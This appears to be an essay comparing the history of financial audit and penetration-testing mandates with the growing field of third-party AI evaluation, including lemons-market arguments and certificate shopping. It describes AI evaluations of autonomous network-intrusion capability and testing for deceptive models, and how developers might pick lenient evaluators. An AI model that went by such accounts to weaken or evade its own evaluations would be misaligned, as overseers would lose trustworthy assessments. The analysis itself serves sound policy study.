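# What financial auditing and penetration testing suggest about the growth of AI evaluation

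## How audits, penetration tests and AI evaluations came to be bought

Financial auditing and penetration testing are industries in which experts examine an organization for a fee, usually paid by the organization itself. In a financial audit, an independent accountant examines whether a company's financial statements give a fair picture of its business. In a penetration test, hired experts try, with permission, to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Many organizations buy these services because a mandate (a law, a regulation or a binding contract term) requires them to. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. AI evaluation is much younger than auditing or penetration testing, but it has grown quickly since 2023, and mandates for it began to appear in 2026.

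People who worry about where that leads often argue from the two older industries, but they draw opposite lessons, partly because the history is easy to get wrong. Some customers were already buying audits voluntarily before Congress required them, and penetration tests before the card companies did. The effect of each mandate depended a good deal on how many such customers there were.

### What each examiner does

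A company's managers write its financial statements, and an auditor checks them for material misstatements, meaning errors or frauds large enough to mislead someone who relies on the numbers. The auditor aims for "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The auditor then writes a short opinion that is issued with the accounts. Investors and lenders rely on this opinion, though few of them ever meet the auditor.

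*Value of the Audit* (2021), a booklet from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, gives the example of a company that learns it is responsible for tens of thousands of barrels of buried industrial waste, now leaking into a town's water supply. The managers hire engineers to plan a clean-up that may last 30 or 40 years, ask lawyers whether former owners of the site must share the cost, and record a single estimated liability in the accounts. To decide whether that estimate is reasonable, the auditor checks the data behind it, has her own experts review the engineers' work, considers the lawyers' view, and recalculates the estimate under other plausible assumptions to see how much it changes. Readers of the annual report see the estimate and the auditor's opinion, but almost none of this work.

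A penetration tester, by contrast, writes a private, detailed account of how she broke in. For example, a chain of shops might keep its customers' card numbers on a few servers separated from the rest of its network. The tester starts from an ordinary office connection and finds a staff web page that passes whatever she types straight to a database. She uses the page to extract an administrator's password, then uses the password to reach the card servers. Her report describes each step so that the chain's engineers, who are its main readers, can repeat the attack and then block it. Other readers, such as a bank, a large customer or an assessor with a checklist, want proof that a test took place.

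A developer about to release an AI model might want to know whether it could break into a company's network without human help. To test this, an evaluator builds a mock network, gives the model tools for typing commands and reading the results, and sets it tasks of increasing difficulty. She runs each task many times because a model rarely does exactly the same thing twice. She then calculates the success rate for each task and judges what those rates mean for real networks. The developer may use the results to decide whether to release the model or add safeguards. Governments, business customers and the public may also rely on the results if they are shared with them.

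That last judgment is the hardest for an outsider to check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold more generally, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. They propose AI audits, in which a third party checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard. Such an audit may draw on evaluations, but it also examines the company's security, its records and how it makes decisions about safety. People use "audit" loosely in this field. In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) separates technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system does, from process-oriented ones, which examine how its maker manages quality. An evaluation resembles a technology-oriented audit, except that it may have no agreed standard to test against. The auditor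 of the leaking barrels can apply accounting rules, but after the evaluator of the mock network measures a success rate, somebody still has to decide what rate is too high.

### Audits before anyone required them

Mökander dates the modern financial audit to Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required directors to give investors audited statements. The United States had no general federal law of this kind for another ninety years, only rules for particular industries such as the railroads, but American companies took up auditing anyway.

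The share of companies that had audits in the early twentieth century depends on which companies one counts. By 1926 more than 90% of companies trading on the New York Stock Exchange had auditors, according to the Center for Audit Quality, though the exchange did not yet require it. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) covers a broader group. It uses auditors' statements found in the surviving annual reports of 1,528 public companies, some of them on smaller exchanges or traded off-exchange. Under 30% of these companies had an audit in 1900. By 1933, the last year before the federal requirement for annual reports, the share was about 80%.

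The standard economic explanation for why companies pay for inspections that nobody requires starts from the split between owners and managers. Investors cannot see what managers do with their money, so they hold some of it back or ask for better terms. Managers can raise capital more cheaply if an outside auditor makes their accounts credible. The Center for Audit Quality tells the history this way, with investors driving the demand for audits.

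That account is probably too simple. *A Reexamination of the Development of the Accounting Profession* (Sriram, 1997) quotes a speaker at the 1904 World Congress of Accountants who said the auditor's duty was to the company and not to its stockholders. In an April 1933 letter, the accounting firm Seidman and Seidman still held that audits and company reports were not for stockholders. Audits were also narrower than the word now suggests. In an October 1933 letter on the scope of audits, a committee of the New York Stock Exchange (1933) noted that the usual examination would not normally uncover theft by employees, and agreed that large companies should leave that detailed checking to their own staff. So the 80% figure shows that companies wanted an accountant's signature, but not that shareholders were getting the audit they would get today.

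The exchange, a private body, had meanwhile begun using access to its market to make companies buy audits, a year or two before Congress did. From April 1932 it asked companies that wanted a listing to commit to annual audits, and in January 1933 it announced that listing applications after July 31 of that year must include an independent accountant's certificate.

### The Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934

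After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies issuing new securities to include audited accounts in the prospectus, the document that offers the securities to the public. The Act also let investors sue an auditor for negligence. Until then, an outsider with no contract with the auditor generally had to prove fraud or, after a 1931 court case, gross negligence. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could require audits of exchange-listed companies' annual reports. The SEC began doing so within months.

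The drafters of the 1933 Act gave little thought to audits at first, according to the SEC Historical Society, and later debated whether government employees, rather than private accountants, should carry them out. A Colonel Carter, apparently the only representative of the organized profession to testify before the Senate committee, helped to persuade it to rely on independent accountants. The profession argued, among other things, that almost every company on the New York exchange already had an independent accountant. The SEC Historical Society's *431 Days* describes the result as a boon for accountants, but says they were unenthusiastic because they feared penalties for misstatements and government control.

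The 1934 mandate was slow to increase the number of audits. Bourveau and colleagues estimate that it raised the share of audited companies by at most 8 percentage points. The share was 15.6 points higher after 1934 than its average before, but it had been climbing for decades, and once they allow for that trend the increase is between 4 and 6 points. They also compared companies under the mandate with companies outside it, such as those traded off-exchange and the railroads, which already had federal inspectors. The differences were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

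Some of the audits that look voluntary in 1933 may have been early compliance, since companies could see regulation coming after 1929 and the exchange was pressing them from 1932. The study also notes that the mandate forced audits on some large companies that had held out, and that these may have mattered more than their number suggests. But the climb began around 1900, too early to be explained by anticipation of a 1934 law. The later version of the study, *Public company auditing around the securities exchange act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2025), concludes that early regulation seems mostly to have codified what the profession already did. *What the ESG field can learn*, ESSEC Knowledge's summary of that version, puts the audit rate at almost 90% by 1940.

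The United States had about 15,000 certified public accountants in 1933 and now has well over half a million, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery*. Many of them do tax or corporate work, and the economy also grew, so the mandate accounts for only some unknown part of the increase.

### Sarbanes-Oxley

For almost seventy years after the Securities Acts, the auditing profession largely supervised itself. That ended with the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, two large companies whose published accounts had hidden the state of their business. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed auditing in three ways that matter here.

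The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited what else an auditor could sell to an audit client. Section 201 bans services including bookkeeping, the design of financial software and internal auditing. The act also widened the audit. Under Section 404, managers must assess their company's internal controls (the checks and procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts) each year, and the outside auditor must report on that assessment. Larger companies came under the auditor requirement in 2004. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from that requirement, and in 2012 exempted newer public companies for up to five years.

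The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body under the SEC's supervision. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, writes the standards they must follow, inspects their work, and can investigate and punish them.

Audit fees rose sharply in the early 2000s. The best-known figures come from *Auditor Compensation Pattern Of S&P 500 Corporations* (Pandit, Subrahmanyam and Rubenfield, 2007), which uses the fee disclosures of 312 large companies. These companies paid $972 million in audit fees in 2001 and $2,809 million in 2004, nearly three times as much, while their revenues grew by 17%. Their total payments to auditors, including consulting, rose only from about $3.4 billion to $3.7 billion, because spending on other services fell. The SEC had also widened its definition of "audit fees" in the meantime, and Pandit and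 colleagues could not rule out that companies had moved other charges under that heading, so the near-tripling overstates the growth in auditing by an unknown amount.

Two other sets of figures suggest that much of the rise was real. Researchers at the University of Nebraska at Omaha found that 633 of the thousand largest US companies paid over $3.6 billion for their 2004 audits, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier (Insurance Journal, 2005). A change in labels is unlikely to explain a jump of more than 60% in the year internal-control audits began. Evans and Schwartz (2011), in *Was It Market Power or Sarbanes-Oxley?*, tested whether fees rose because Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron had left only four big audit firms, which could then charge more. They followed several thousand companies from 2000 to 2006, in effect comparing each with itself in other years. An internal-control review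 raised audit fees by 43% at companies with more than $1 billion in assets and by 72% at those with less than $250 million. Reduced competition had a much smaller effect, and only on the biggest clients' fees.

The premium seems to have shrunk since. Among companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023, GAO found a median fee increase of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. GAO warns that its sample of 96 companies does not represent the whole market. But some shrinkage makes sense, because the PCAOB cut procedures it considered unnecessary in 2007, and companies and auditors have had two decades of practice.

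Of the two American mandates, the 1934 requirement hardly changed how many companies bought an audit, while Sarbanes-Oxley changed how much work went into each audit and made someone responsible for checking that work.

### Penetration tests, from tiger teams to the card companies

Penetration testing started inside government. In the 1970s US defense agencies wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and needed to know whether users could access files they weren't cleared for. The agencies sent in "tiger teams", small groups of specialists with permission to try to break into the system, who usually succeeded. In 1974 two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, reported breaking into Multics, an operating system designed with far more attention to security than most. Results like theirs contributed to research on building systems that would resist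 attack. There was no market for these tests, since the government ordered them and often employed the testers.

Penetration testing became a commercial business in the 1990s, when companies connected their internal networks to the internet. Specialist consultancies, IBM and the consulting arms of the big accounting firms all sold tests. Software that automatically searched for known weaknesses appeared at about the same time. One such program, SATAN, caused a small panic in 1995 because anyone could get it for free. Companies have therefore been able to buy both cheap automated checks and expensive human tests almost from the beginning.

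The payment card industry issued the mandate that spread both of them. Visa, Mastercard and the other card companies had each run their own security program, so a shop that took several cards had to follow several sets of rules. In December 2004 the companies agreed on a common standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and in 2006 they set up a council to maintain it. It covers any organization that stores, processes or transmits card data. The card companies enforce it through contracts with the banks that handle shops' card payments. Each bank in turn binds its shops, which can face charges or lose the ability to take cards if they fail to comply. The New York Stock Exchange did something similar in 1933, with a stock listing at stake instead of the ability to take cards.

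PCI DSS has twelve main requirements, one of which covers regular testing. Others cover matters such as firewalls, encryption, access to card data and logging. The largest merchants must have a formal assessment every year, while smaller ones generally fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. A small shop that hands its payments entirely to a specialist provider often doesn't need to buy a penetration test.

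Where testing does apply, the standard asks for two separate things. A vulnerability scan is an automated check for known weaknesses. A penetration test goes on to exploit the weaknesses and find out where they lead. Buyers and sellers have long mixed them up, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for version 3.0 of the standard, sets them side by side to clear up the confusion:

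| | Vulnerability scan | Penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identify, rank and report weaknesses | Find ways to exploit weaknesses and defeat security features |
| Frequency | At least quarterly, or after significant changes | At least yearly, and upon significant changes |
| Method | Automated tools, with a manual check of the results | Manual work, which may include automated tools |
| Report | Potential risks from known weaknesses, ranked by severity score | Each weakness the tester verified, with how and how far an attacker could exploit it |
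| Duration | Seconds to minutes per machine | Days or weeks |

Version 4, now in force, keeps the quarterly and yearly schedule. At the shop chain described earlier, a scan might have flagged the staff web page as a possible problem and given it a severity score, but it would not have shown that the page led to the card numbers.

The card industry's security standard requires the penetration test to cover the boundary around the systems that hold card data, both from the internet and from inside the company's network. The test must also check that the controls separating those systems from the company's other systems work. It need not cover systems that have no bearing on the safety of card data, however valuable they are to the company. The PCI Security Standards Council advises clients to give the tester some information about the system in advance, because a tester who starts with none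 may spend more time and money for a less complete result. The standard is stricter about who runs the cheaper external scans than about who runs the deeper penetration test. A vendor approved by the council must run the scans, but a company's own staff may carry out the penetration test if they have the skills.

It is harder to estimate how much business PCI DSS created for penetration testers than how much the federal mandate created for auditors. US public companies must disclose what they pay their auditors, and old annual reports show which companies had an auditor in 1900. Companies didn't have to disclose whether they bought a penetration test in 2003, so there is no baseline, and estimates of the market's size come mostly from firms that sell market research. But American auditing had decades to build up voluntary customers and working habits before its mandate, while commercial penetration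 testing had roughly one decade before PCI DSS.

### AI evaluation since 2023

Much AI evaluation takes place inside the companies that build the models. The main outside evaluators are nonprofits, firms and government institutes. The nonprofits include METR, known for measuring how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, and Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave. The firms range from small security companies to the large accounting networks. Mökander found that Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC all offered some form of AI assurance by 2023. The government institutes include Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Outside evaluators who want more than public access have to negotiate for it. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts that give the developer substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication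 of the work, and whose terms the public rarely sees.

Most of these bodies are very new. METR became a separate organization in 2023, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, started the same year. Britain set up its institute that November, and the United States followed soon after. By January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* had authors from more than two dozen organizations, including an AI insurance company and UL Solutions, a long-established product-testing business. This growth in the number of participants is easier to see than growth in spending or in the depth of assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, and it places the best current practice at the lowest of four levels of confidence that an AI audit can give.

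### Three feared outcomes

One fear about what happens next is commoditization, where buyers treat competing tests as interchangeable and choose on price, so careful testers lose contracts to quick ones. Another is minimum-standard testing, where testers do only what the rules require, whatever the actual risk. Brundage and colleagues warn against AI audits turning into this kind of "checkbox exercise". Routine testing might also cause displacement, reducing deeper research outside the testing market by drawing away people, money or attention. A final fear is crowding, where so many people enter evaluation that each newcomer achieves less there than they would elsewhere.

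Any of these could happen without the others, though people tend to treat them as one story of decline. Testing to a minimum standard can be expensive. The internal-control audits of 2004 cost a great deal, and a high fee doesn't oblige an auditor to look further than the rule requires. Cheap testing can also be good at what it does. Vulnerability scans are about the closest thing computer security has to a commodity, and a company that runs them every night gets far more than the four a year that the card companies ask for, at a low price. The scans do harm mainly when somebody sells them as penetration tests.

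AI evaluation can displace safety research even if the quality of evaluations doesn't fall. Excellent, well-paid evaluations that went much deeper than any law demanded would need the same people who might otherwise be working out how to make models safe, and evaluators could afford to hire them. Testing that had decayed into an automated routine would need few such people. To some extent, then, cheaper testing draws fewer researchers away, although it can still displace research if a board or a government takes the certificate as proof that the problem is solved and stops paying for anything else. A regulator who responds to shallow tests by demanding deeper ones will usually be asking for more hours from the same small group of experts.

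## The view that required testing becomes a cheap commodity

People who expect mandates to turn testing into a cheap commodity usually have one of two kinds of customer in mind. The first wants a good test but won't pay extra for one because it can't tell which tests are good. The second can tell, but only wants the certificate. Either kind alone is enough to push down price and quality, and critics often describe both together. But fixing one problem can make the other worse. For example, a public ranking of testers from strictest to most lenient would help the first kind of customer find a good test, but it would also help the second find an easy certificate.

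### Customers who cannot judge quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to explain how buyers who can't judge quality can drive good sellers out of a market. An owner knows whether her car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer doesn't, so both kinds of car sell for the same price. That price is too low to tempt the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars left for sale are lemons.

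The same thing could happen to penetration tests. In an invented example, a careful test costs the seller $30,000 to carry out and is worth $40,000 to the customer in break-ins avoided, while a superficial test costs $5,000 and is worth $8,000. Customers know that half of all sellers are careful but can't tell which ones. A test from a seller picked at random is worth $24,000 on average, so customers won't pay more than that. At $24,000 a careful seller loses $6,000 on every test, so she leaves the market or switches to superficial tests. Once customers realize that only superficial tests are left, the price drops to somewhere between $5,000 and $8,000. The buyer and seller together then gain $3,000 from each test, when they would have gained $10,000 from a careful one.

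With these figures, careful sellers could survive if they made up at least 69% of the market, because the average test would then be worth $30,000. But that wouldn't last long. At that price, a superficial seller would make $25,000 on each test while a careful one broke even, and the careful one could switch to just running a scanner at any time. This makes the problem worse than in the used-car market, where a seller can't quickly turn a good car into a lemon and keep the difference.

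Akerlof's own model has many grades of car instead of two, and ends with no sales. Quality, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners whose cars have a quality of *p* or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of *p*/2. A buyer values that car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. This is true at any price, so nobody buys.

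A mandate would change that outcome, because a company that must have a test can't leave the market and keeps buying the cheapest one that qualifies. Sales could therefore look healthy, or even grow, while the quality of the tests collapsed.

Haroon Meer applied Akerlof's model to penetration testing in a 2011 talk at 44Con, a London security conference. His research firm, Thinkst, published the annotated slides the next year as *Penetration Testing considered Harmful Today*. In them, Meer argued that testing companies "almost perfectly demonstrate" a market for lemons. His talk suggests why customers find it hard to judge what they have bought. One tester might break in through a flaw that nobody else knows about, another through reused passwords, and a third by sending staff a convincing fake email. All three succeed and write a report, but each has missed the ways in that the others found.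 The customer sees an alarming result and concludes that the test was thorough.

Meer gave no prices and didn't count how many careful testers had left the business, so the talk shows that the conditions for a lemons market existed, not that the market had collapsed. The lemons argument was also only one step in a broader case, which Meer (2012) summarized in a mailing-list message with the same title: penetration testing had become a necessary activity without helping very much. That would be a problem even if every customer could pick out the best tester.

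Better evidence about customers comes from Britain. For *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (2016), Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 people who sold tests, bought them or ran the industry's coordinating bodies. Clients often couldn't tell providers apart, even those with official approval. One client complained of almost needing to be an expert to hire one. Sellers said that clients chose mainly on price. Sellers also disagreed about what a penetration test was, and many didn't exploit the weaknesses they found unless the client asked.

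Clients with large in-house technical teams generally saw the most variation in report quality, while smaller clients were the most satisfied. One client said some reports were "basically a Nessus output in PDF format" (Nessus is a popular scanning program). This difference between large and small clients is what one would expect if small clients couldn't tell how bad some reports were. But large companies may also see more variation because they buy more tests and have more reports to compare. The study quotes only eight clients on this point.

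Sellers also have some reason to withhold details from customers. The tester in the shop-chain example wrote down every step so that the engineers could repeat her attack. Only nine of the 32 providers in the study said they included the command or script needed to repeat an attack. Most offered to retest instead, usually for a further fee, and one called leaving the details out a "business decision".

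### Customers who only want the certificate

Now suppose customers can judge tests perfectly. A customer needs a certificate to win a contract worth $25,000 in profit, and the certificate is the same however the customer earned it.

| | Cost to carry out | Worth to a customer who wants security | Worth to a customer who only wants the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful test | $30,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 |
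| Superficial test | $5,000 | $8,000 | $25,000 |

A customer who only wants the certificate will always choose the superficial test. Even at cost, the careful test would leave the customer $5,000 worse off, while the superficial one would leave it $20,000 better off. Sellers can't charge close to $25,000 for the superficial test, because they will undercut each other until the price is near $5,000. Better information about testers wouldn't change the customer's choice or the price.

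Most companies care at least a little about security, but the argument still applies to them. A careful test costs $25,000 more than a superficial one, so a company will choose the superficial one whenever the extra security is worth less than that to the company, even though it may be worth far more to other people. If thieves steal card numbers from a shop, the shop's customers and their banks bear part of the loss, and the shop has no reason to count that part when it chooses a test.

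Michel (2017), a penetration tester, describes this kind of customer in *The Validity of Penetration Tests*, an article in the journal of ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage computer systems. Michel argues that companies often pursue compliance because it lets them into a market. One example is FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, which Michel describes as opening up an $80 billion federal budget. That budget covered all information technology, not just cloud services, but even a tiny share of it would far exceed the price of a test.

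Even if a company like this hires a good tester, it can limit what she is allowed to look at. In the most drastic case Michel mentions, the security of an entire cloud service was judged from a test of two internet addresses. Providers whose tests were severely limited still gained accreditation. Michel adds that penetration testers often tell stories of companies that can't understand how testers with a wider scope later broke into their accredited systems. These are one practitioner's observations, and Michel allows that some companies set the scope badly because they don't know what systems they have.

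Knowles and colleagues heard similar complaints in Britain, where public bodies needed a test under a government scheme called CHECK to connect to a shared government network. Several clients said that other organizations deliberately narrowed their tests because the scheme punished them for whatever the testers found. One client wanted a broad test, because testing everything at once was cheaper than buying two tests, but said the penalties discouraged it. Punishing customers for what testers find makes a careful test even less attractive. In the invented example, if a careful test had a 40% chance of finding something that would make the customer lose its certificate, the test would be worth $15,000 to that customer instead of $25,000.

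Concern about lenient testers predates most of the penetration-testing industry. In 2001, *Why Information Security is Hard*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, described how the official evaluation of security products such as firewalls and smartcards had changed. Under the American rules known as the Orange Book, the government itself evaluated the products it was going to rely on. A later European scheme had the product's maker pay for the evaluation, and the international standard called the Common Criteria did the same, with commercial laboratories doing the work. Makers could then shop around for the laboratory that would give their product "the easiest ride".

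The designers of these schemes had anticipated this problem. Governments licensed the laboratories, and the threat of losing a license was supposed to stop them from cutting corners. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found the system unsatisfactory in every one, which he blamed partly on a lack of penalties. Disputed cases are a biased sample, because people rarely call in an expert when an evaluation has gone well. But Anderson also noticed that the companies that liked the Common Criteria most were selling products meant to shift legal liability onto someone else, to show that a buyer had taken due care, or to impress people who didn't know much about security. In all three cases, the certificate is valuable even if the evaluation found nothing useful.

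Anderson's paper explains Akerlof's model just before it turns to evaluation, which may be one reason people treat the two arguments as one. But a company can only shop for the easiest laboratory if it knows which one that is. The makers of these products knew what they were buying, though the people who relied on the certificates often didn't.

A government's power to punish a lenient laboratory also depends on its willingness to embarrass itself. Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* describes a dispute from the late 1990s over digital tachographs, which record how long truck drivers have been at the wheel. Britain and Germany thought the French proposals were insecure. The French wrote a specification that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government accepted some loss of road safety and let the French win, rather than challenge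 the evaluation and undermine confidence in its own system of licensed laboratories.

The two kinds of customer can also affect each other, so a mandate could spoil a voluntary market that worked. This is probably the most worrying version of the argument for anyone designing a mandate. For example, a market with no mandate might have 80 careful sellers and 20 superficial ones. A customer choosing at random expects a test worth $33,600, which is enough to keep the careful sellers in business. Then a mandate brings in customers who only want certificates, and 100 new superficial sellers set up to serve them. Careful sellers now make up 40% of the market, and the average test is worth $20,800. The original customers will no longer pay $30,000 for the kind of test they were buying a year earlier.

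### The same argument about AI

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, come closest to describing this problem in a real market for AI audits. A New York City law, with rules in effect since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Lam and colleagues write that little or nothing prevents auditors from making their audits as easy to pass as possible to win business. Companies can go "opinion shopping" for an auditor likely to reach a favorable conclusion. An auditor that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires therefore takes a business risk.

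All six authors work for a company that sells these audits. The law only requires an audit to calculate how differently a tool treats people by race and sex, but they also check who in the audited company is responsible for bias and whether that company has assessed the risks properly. They are complaining about cheaper rivals, so they know the market well but have an interest in describing it this way. They don't measure how often opinion shopping happens. The law requires a recent audit and a public summary of the results, but the tool doesn't have to pass. That removes one reason to look for a lenient auditor, although a company would still prefer to publish flattering numbers.

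Competition could also lower standards among the organizations that train auditors. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) points out that several bodies have begun to offer certificates in AI auditing or governance. If more join them, they may compete by making their courses cheaper and faster. The paper argues that governments should set minimum requirements for training and credentials. These requirements would remove some of the worst auditors from the pool that ignorant customers choose from. They would also raise the quality of the cheapest audit a certificate-hunter could buy, although the certificate-hunter would still choose the cheapest.

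Faveri and colleagues also report that demand for AI auditors far exceeds supply, and that the shortage can make audits slower and more expensive. The worry that audits will become a cheap commodity is therefore about what happens once supply catches up, or once a government decides it can't wait and accepts people with less training. An earlier paper, *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023), describes a trade-off in letting companies choose among competing auditors. The choice gives companies flexibility and may save money, but the competition may reduce the overall quality of audits.

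People have raised the same worry about the teams that evaluate the most powerful AI models. Suppose a government required developers to get a certificate from an approved evaluator before releasing a model or training one beyond a certain size. If several evaluators competed for the work, developers would be tempted to choose the one least likely to stop them. If developers instead bought evaluations because they feared a public failure, evaluators might compete to find the most problems. Even then, they might concentrate on flaws that are easy to find and demonstrate, and neglect rare ones that could be catastrophic, because a developer can count the flaws in a report but can't easily tell how hard the evaluator looked for others.

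### Whether reputation and liability can protect careful sellers

One reply is that people often buy things they can't judge, and those markets don't usually collapse. Akerlof himself listed several institutions that make up for buyers' ignorance, including guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licenses. A brand name works partly because disappointed customers can retaliate by not buying the brand again.

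A tester has more reason to protect her reputation by being honest when she has more to lose and is more likely to be caught. Suppose that a tester with a good reputation can charge $38,000 and makes $8,000 on each careful test. With ten clients a year, she can expect to make $400,000 over five years. If she secretly gives one client a superficial test, she saves $25,000. If exposure would lose her all of that future profit, she does better by being honest as long as the chance of exposure is more than 6.25%. A tester with only one client a year has $40,000 to lose, so the chance would have to be more than 62.5%. Reputation therefore works better for large firms than for small ones. The drawback is that, as Akerlof warned, institutions that make up for buyers' ignorance tend to concentrate power in a few hands.

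The chance that a bad test will be exposed may not be high. A break-in doesn't prove that the last test was bad. When hackers broke into Sony and the defense company Lockheed, Meer told other testers that the same thing could have happened to any of their clients a month after a test. A year without a break-in is even weaker evidence of a test's quality. The best check is probably a second test by someone else, which large companies can afford and their own staff can compare with the first.

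Customers like that exist. SensePost's *Pentesting in the spotlight* (2012), a reply to Meer, says the testing firm's clients mostly use tests as part of a broader strategy, and that client and tester learn more about the client's weaknesses with each round. A customer who returns every year and acts on the findings has a fair chance of noticing that a tester has become lazy. SensePost was defending its own business, though, and its clients may not be typical.

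In Akerlof's model, good and bad cars sell for the same price, but Bos (2025), in *Apples, Pears, and Oranges*, writes of customers who get "wildly different quotes" for what is supposed to be the same test. If firms can win business at the higher prices, some customers must believe they can tell better tests from worse ones. However, Bos works for a firm that advertises itself as more thorough than others, and the article's opening claim that penetration testing "is not a commodity service" suggests that plenty of customers still treat it as one.

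A reputation for strictness protects careful sellers only when customers want careful work, and it gives customers who want an easy certificate a reason to go elsewhere. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) report that evaluation laboratories with high standards complained of losing business because of them. Eleven years after Anderson's first paper on the subject, the three researchers still knew of no laboratory that had lost its license.

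This could change if the people who read the certificate cared who had issued it. An insurer might offer better terms to companies that had used a strict tester, or a bank might refuse certificates from a lenient one. In the invented example, a superficial test costs $5,000 and leaves the customer $20,000 ahead, so its certificate is worth $25,000. A $30,000 test would leave the customer better off only if its certificate were worth more than $50,000, over twice as much. Readers can't tell strict testers from lenient ones unless they know who did the testing and what the test covered. Murdoch and colleagues investigated a card-payment terminal that its sellers advertised as having passed an evaluation, although a criminal could tap it with little more than a small hole and a paperclip. They couldn't get a copy of the report or find out which laboratory had evaluated the terminal, so nobody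 outside the scheme could hold the result against the laboratory.

A certificate that is too easy to get can become a bad sign. Anderson and Fuloria cite a 2006 study by Ben Edelman of websites with a seal from TRUSTe, a scheme that vouched for a site's good behavior. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as sites chosen at random. A dishonest site needed the seal more, and buying it was cheaper than cleaning itself up. Anderson and Fuloria conclude that a certificate is informative only if a good company can get one more cheaply than a bad company.

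Liability can make a tester consider the losses of people harmed by a careless test, even when her client doesn't care about them. Those people have to be able to sue her, as investors have been able to sue auditors since 1933. They also have to show that her carelessness contributed to the harm, and she has to be able to pay.

The failure also has to be something the tester was supposed to look for. Faveri and Auld give the example of Rana Plaza, the factory building in Bangladesh that collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers. An inspection company had audited the site against a code of conduct for suppliers, but the code didn't cover whether the building was structurally sound, so the auditor's legal liability never came up. A customer who narrows the scope of a penetration test can similarly protect the tester from lawsuits. Liability could also be limited by what an AI evaluator is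 able to pay. If a model she had approved caused a catastrophe, the damage might be far more than her firm or its insurer could cover, and the threat of a lawsuit would do little to make her more careful about that risk.

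## The view that mandates build a profession whose quality can be supervised

People who favor mandates generally argue that even if some customers buy the cheapest test that qualifies, a government can change which tests qualify. Farley and Lansang (2025), for example, draw on financial auditing to argue that governments should require AI audits, have professional auditors carry them out to established standards, and oversee the auditors. Under such a system, a company that only wanted a certificate would still pick the cheapest auditor, but even that auditor would have to do competent work to stay in business.

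Mandates seem to make a profession bigger, but it is less clear whether anyone can then make it better, because that depends on how much of the auditors' work a supervisor can see.

### What guaranteed customers pay for

A testing firm that is sure of its customers next year can afford to train beginners, who may cost more than they earn at first. It can also build tools that pay for themselves only after many jobs, or specialize in one kind of risk. Regulation drove much of the growth of laboratories that test consumer products, and startups still appear every year to test new kinds of product for dangers. Brundage and colleagues take this as a sign that enough demand could eventually produce qualified AI auditors, though there are few now.

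A profession can try to organize itself without a mandate, but it has little power over its worst members. The IAAA, an association of AI auditors, hopes eventually to investigate members who break its standards, according to IAPP's *A new association wants to professionalize the AI auditing industry*. An auditor it expelled could keep selling audits, but if the law recognized only members' audits, expulsion would end that auditor's business.

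A mandate can also change audits without greatly increasing their number, as the American mandate did in 1934. Bourveau and colleagues found that the content of audits changed significantly afterward, but companies' choice of auditors changed little. Companies had already been choosing auditors with characteristics that suggested independence and competence, so at least some of those that bought audits voluntarily could distinguish between auditors.

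*Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors* (Breuer, Le and Vetter, 2023) studied a mandate that reached much further. Since the 1980s the European Union has required limited-liability companies, including private ones, to have their accounts audited. Countries can exempt private companies that fall below two of three limits, on assets, sales and employees, and they have set those limits differently over time. Because of these differences, the study could compare markets where the mandate covered many companies with markets where it covered few.

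In Germany, the mandate raised a company's chance of having an audit by 63 percentage points, a far bigger effect than the American mandate had. Breuer, Le and Vetter report in ProMarket that when the share of companies under the mandate rose by 10 percentage points, the number of audit firms in a country rose by 7% and a given firm's staff grew by 3%. German employment records also showed more auditors, but their average wage fell. The new firms were smaller, and small firms tended to hire people with lower earning potential. German companies just above the limits were also much less likely to use one of the four biggest audit firms than companies just below them that had chosen to have an audit.

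Breuer and colleagues conclude that mandates mainly expand the low-quality end of the market. They find no significant benefits for productivity, tax collection or well-being. But they infer quality from the kind of firm and auditor, and a small company with simple accounts may not need a Big Four auditor. A growing profession will also have many beginners, so some drop in average experience may simply be part of training them.

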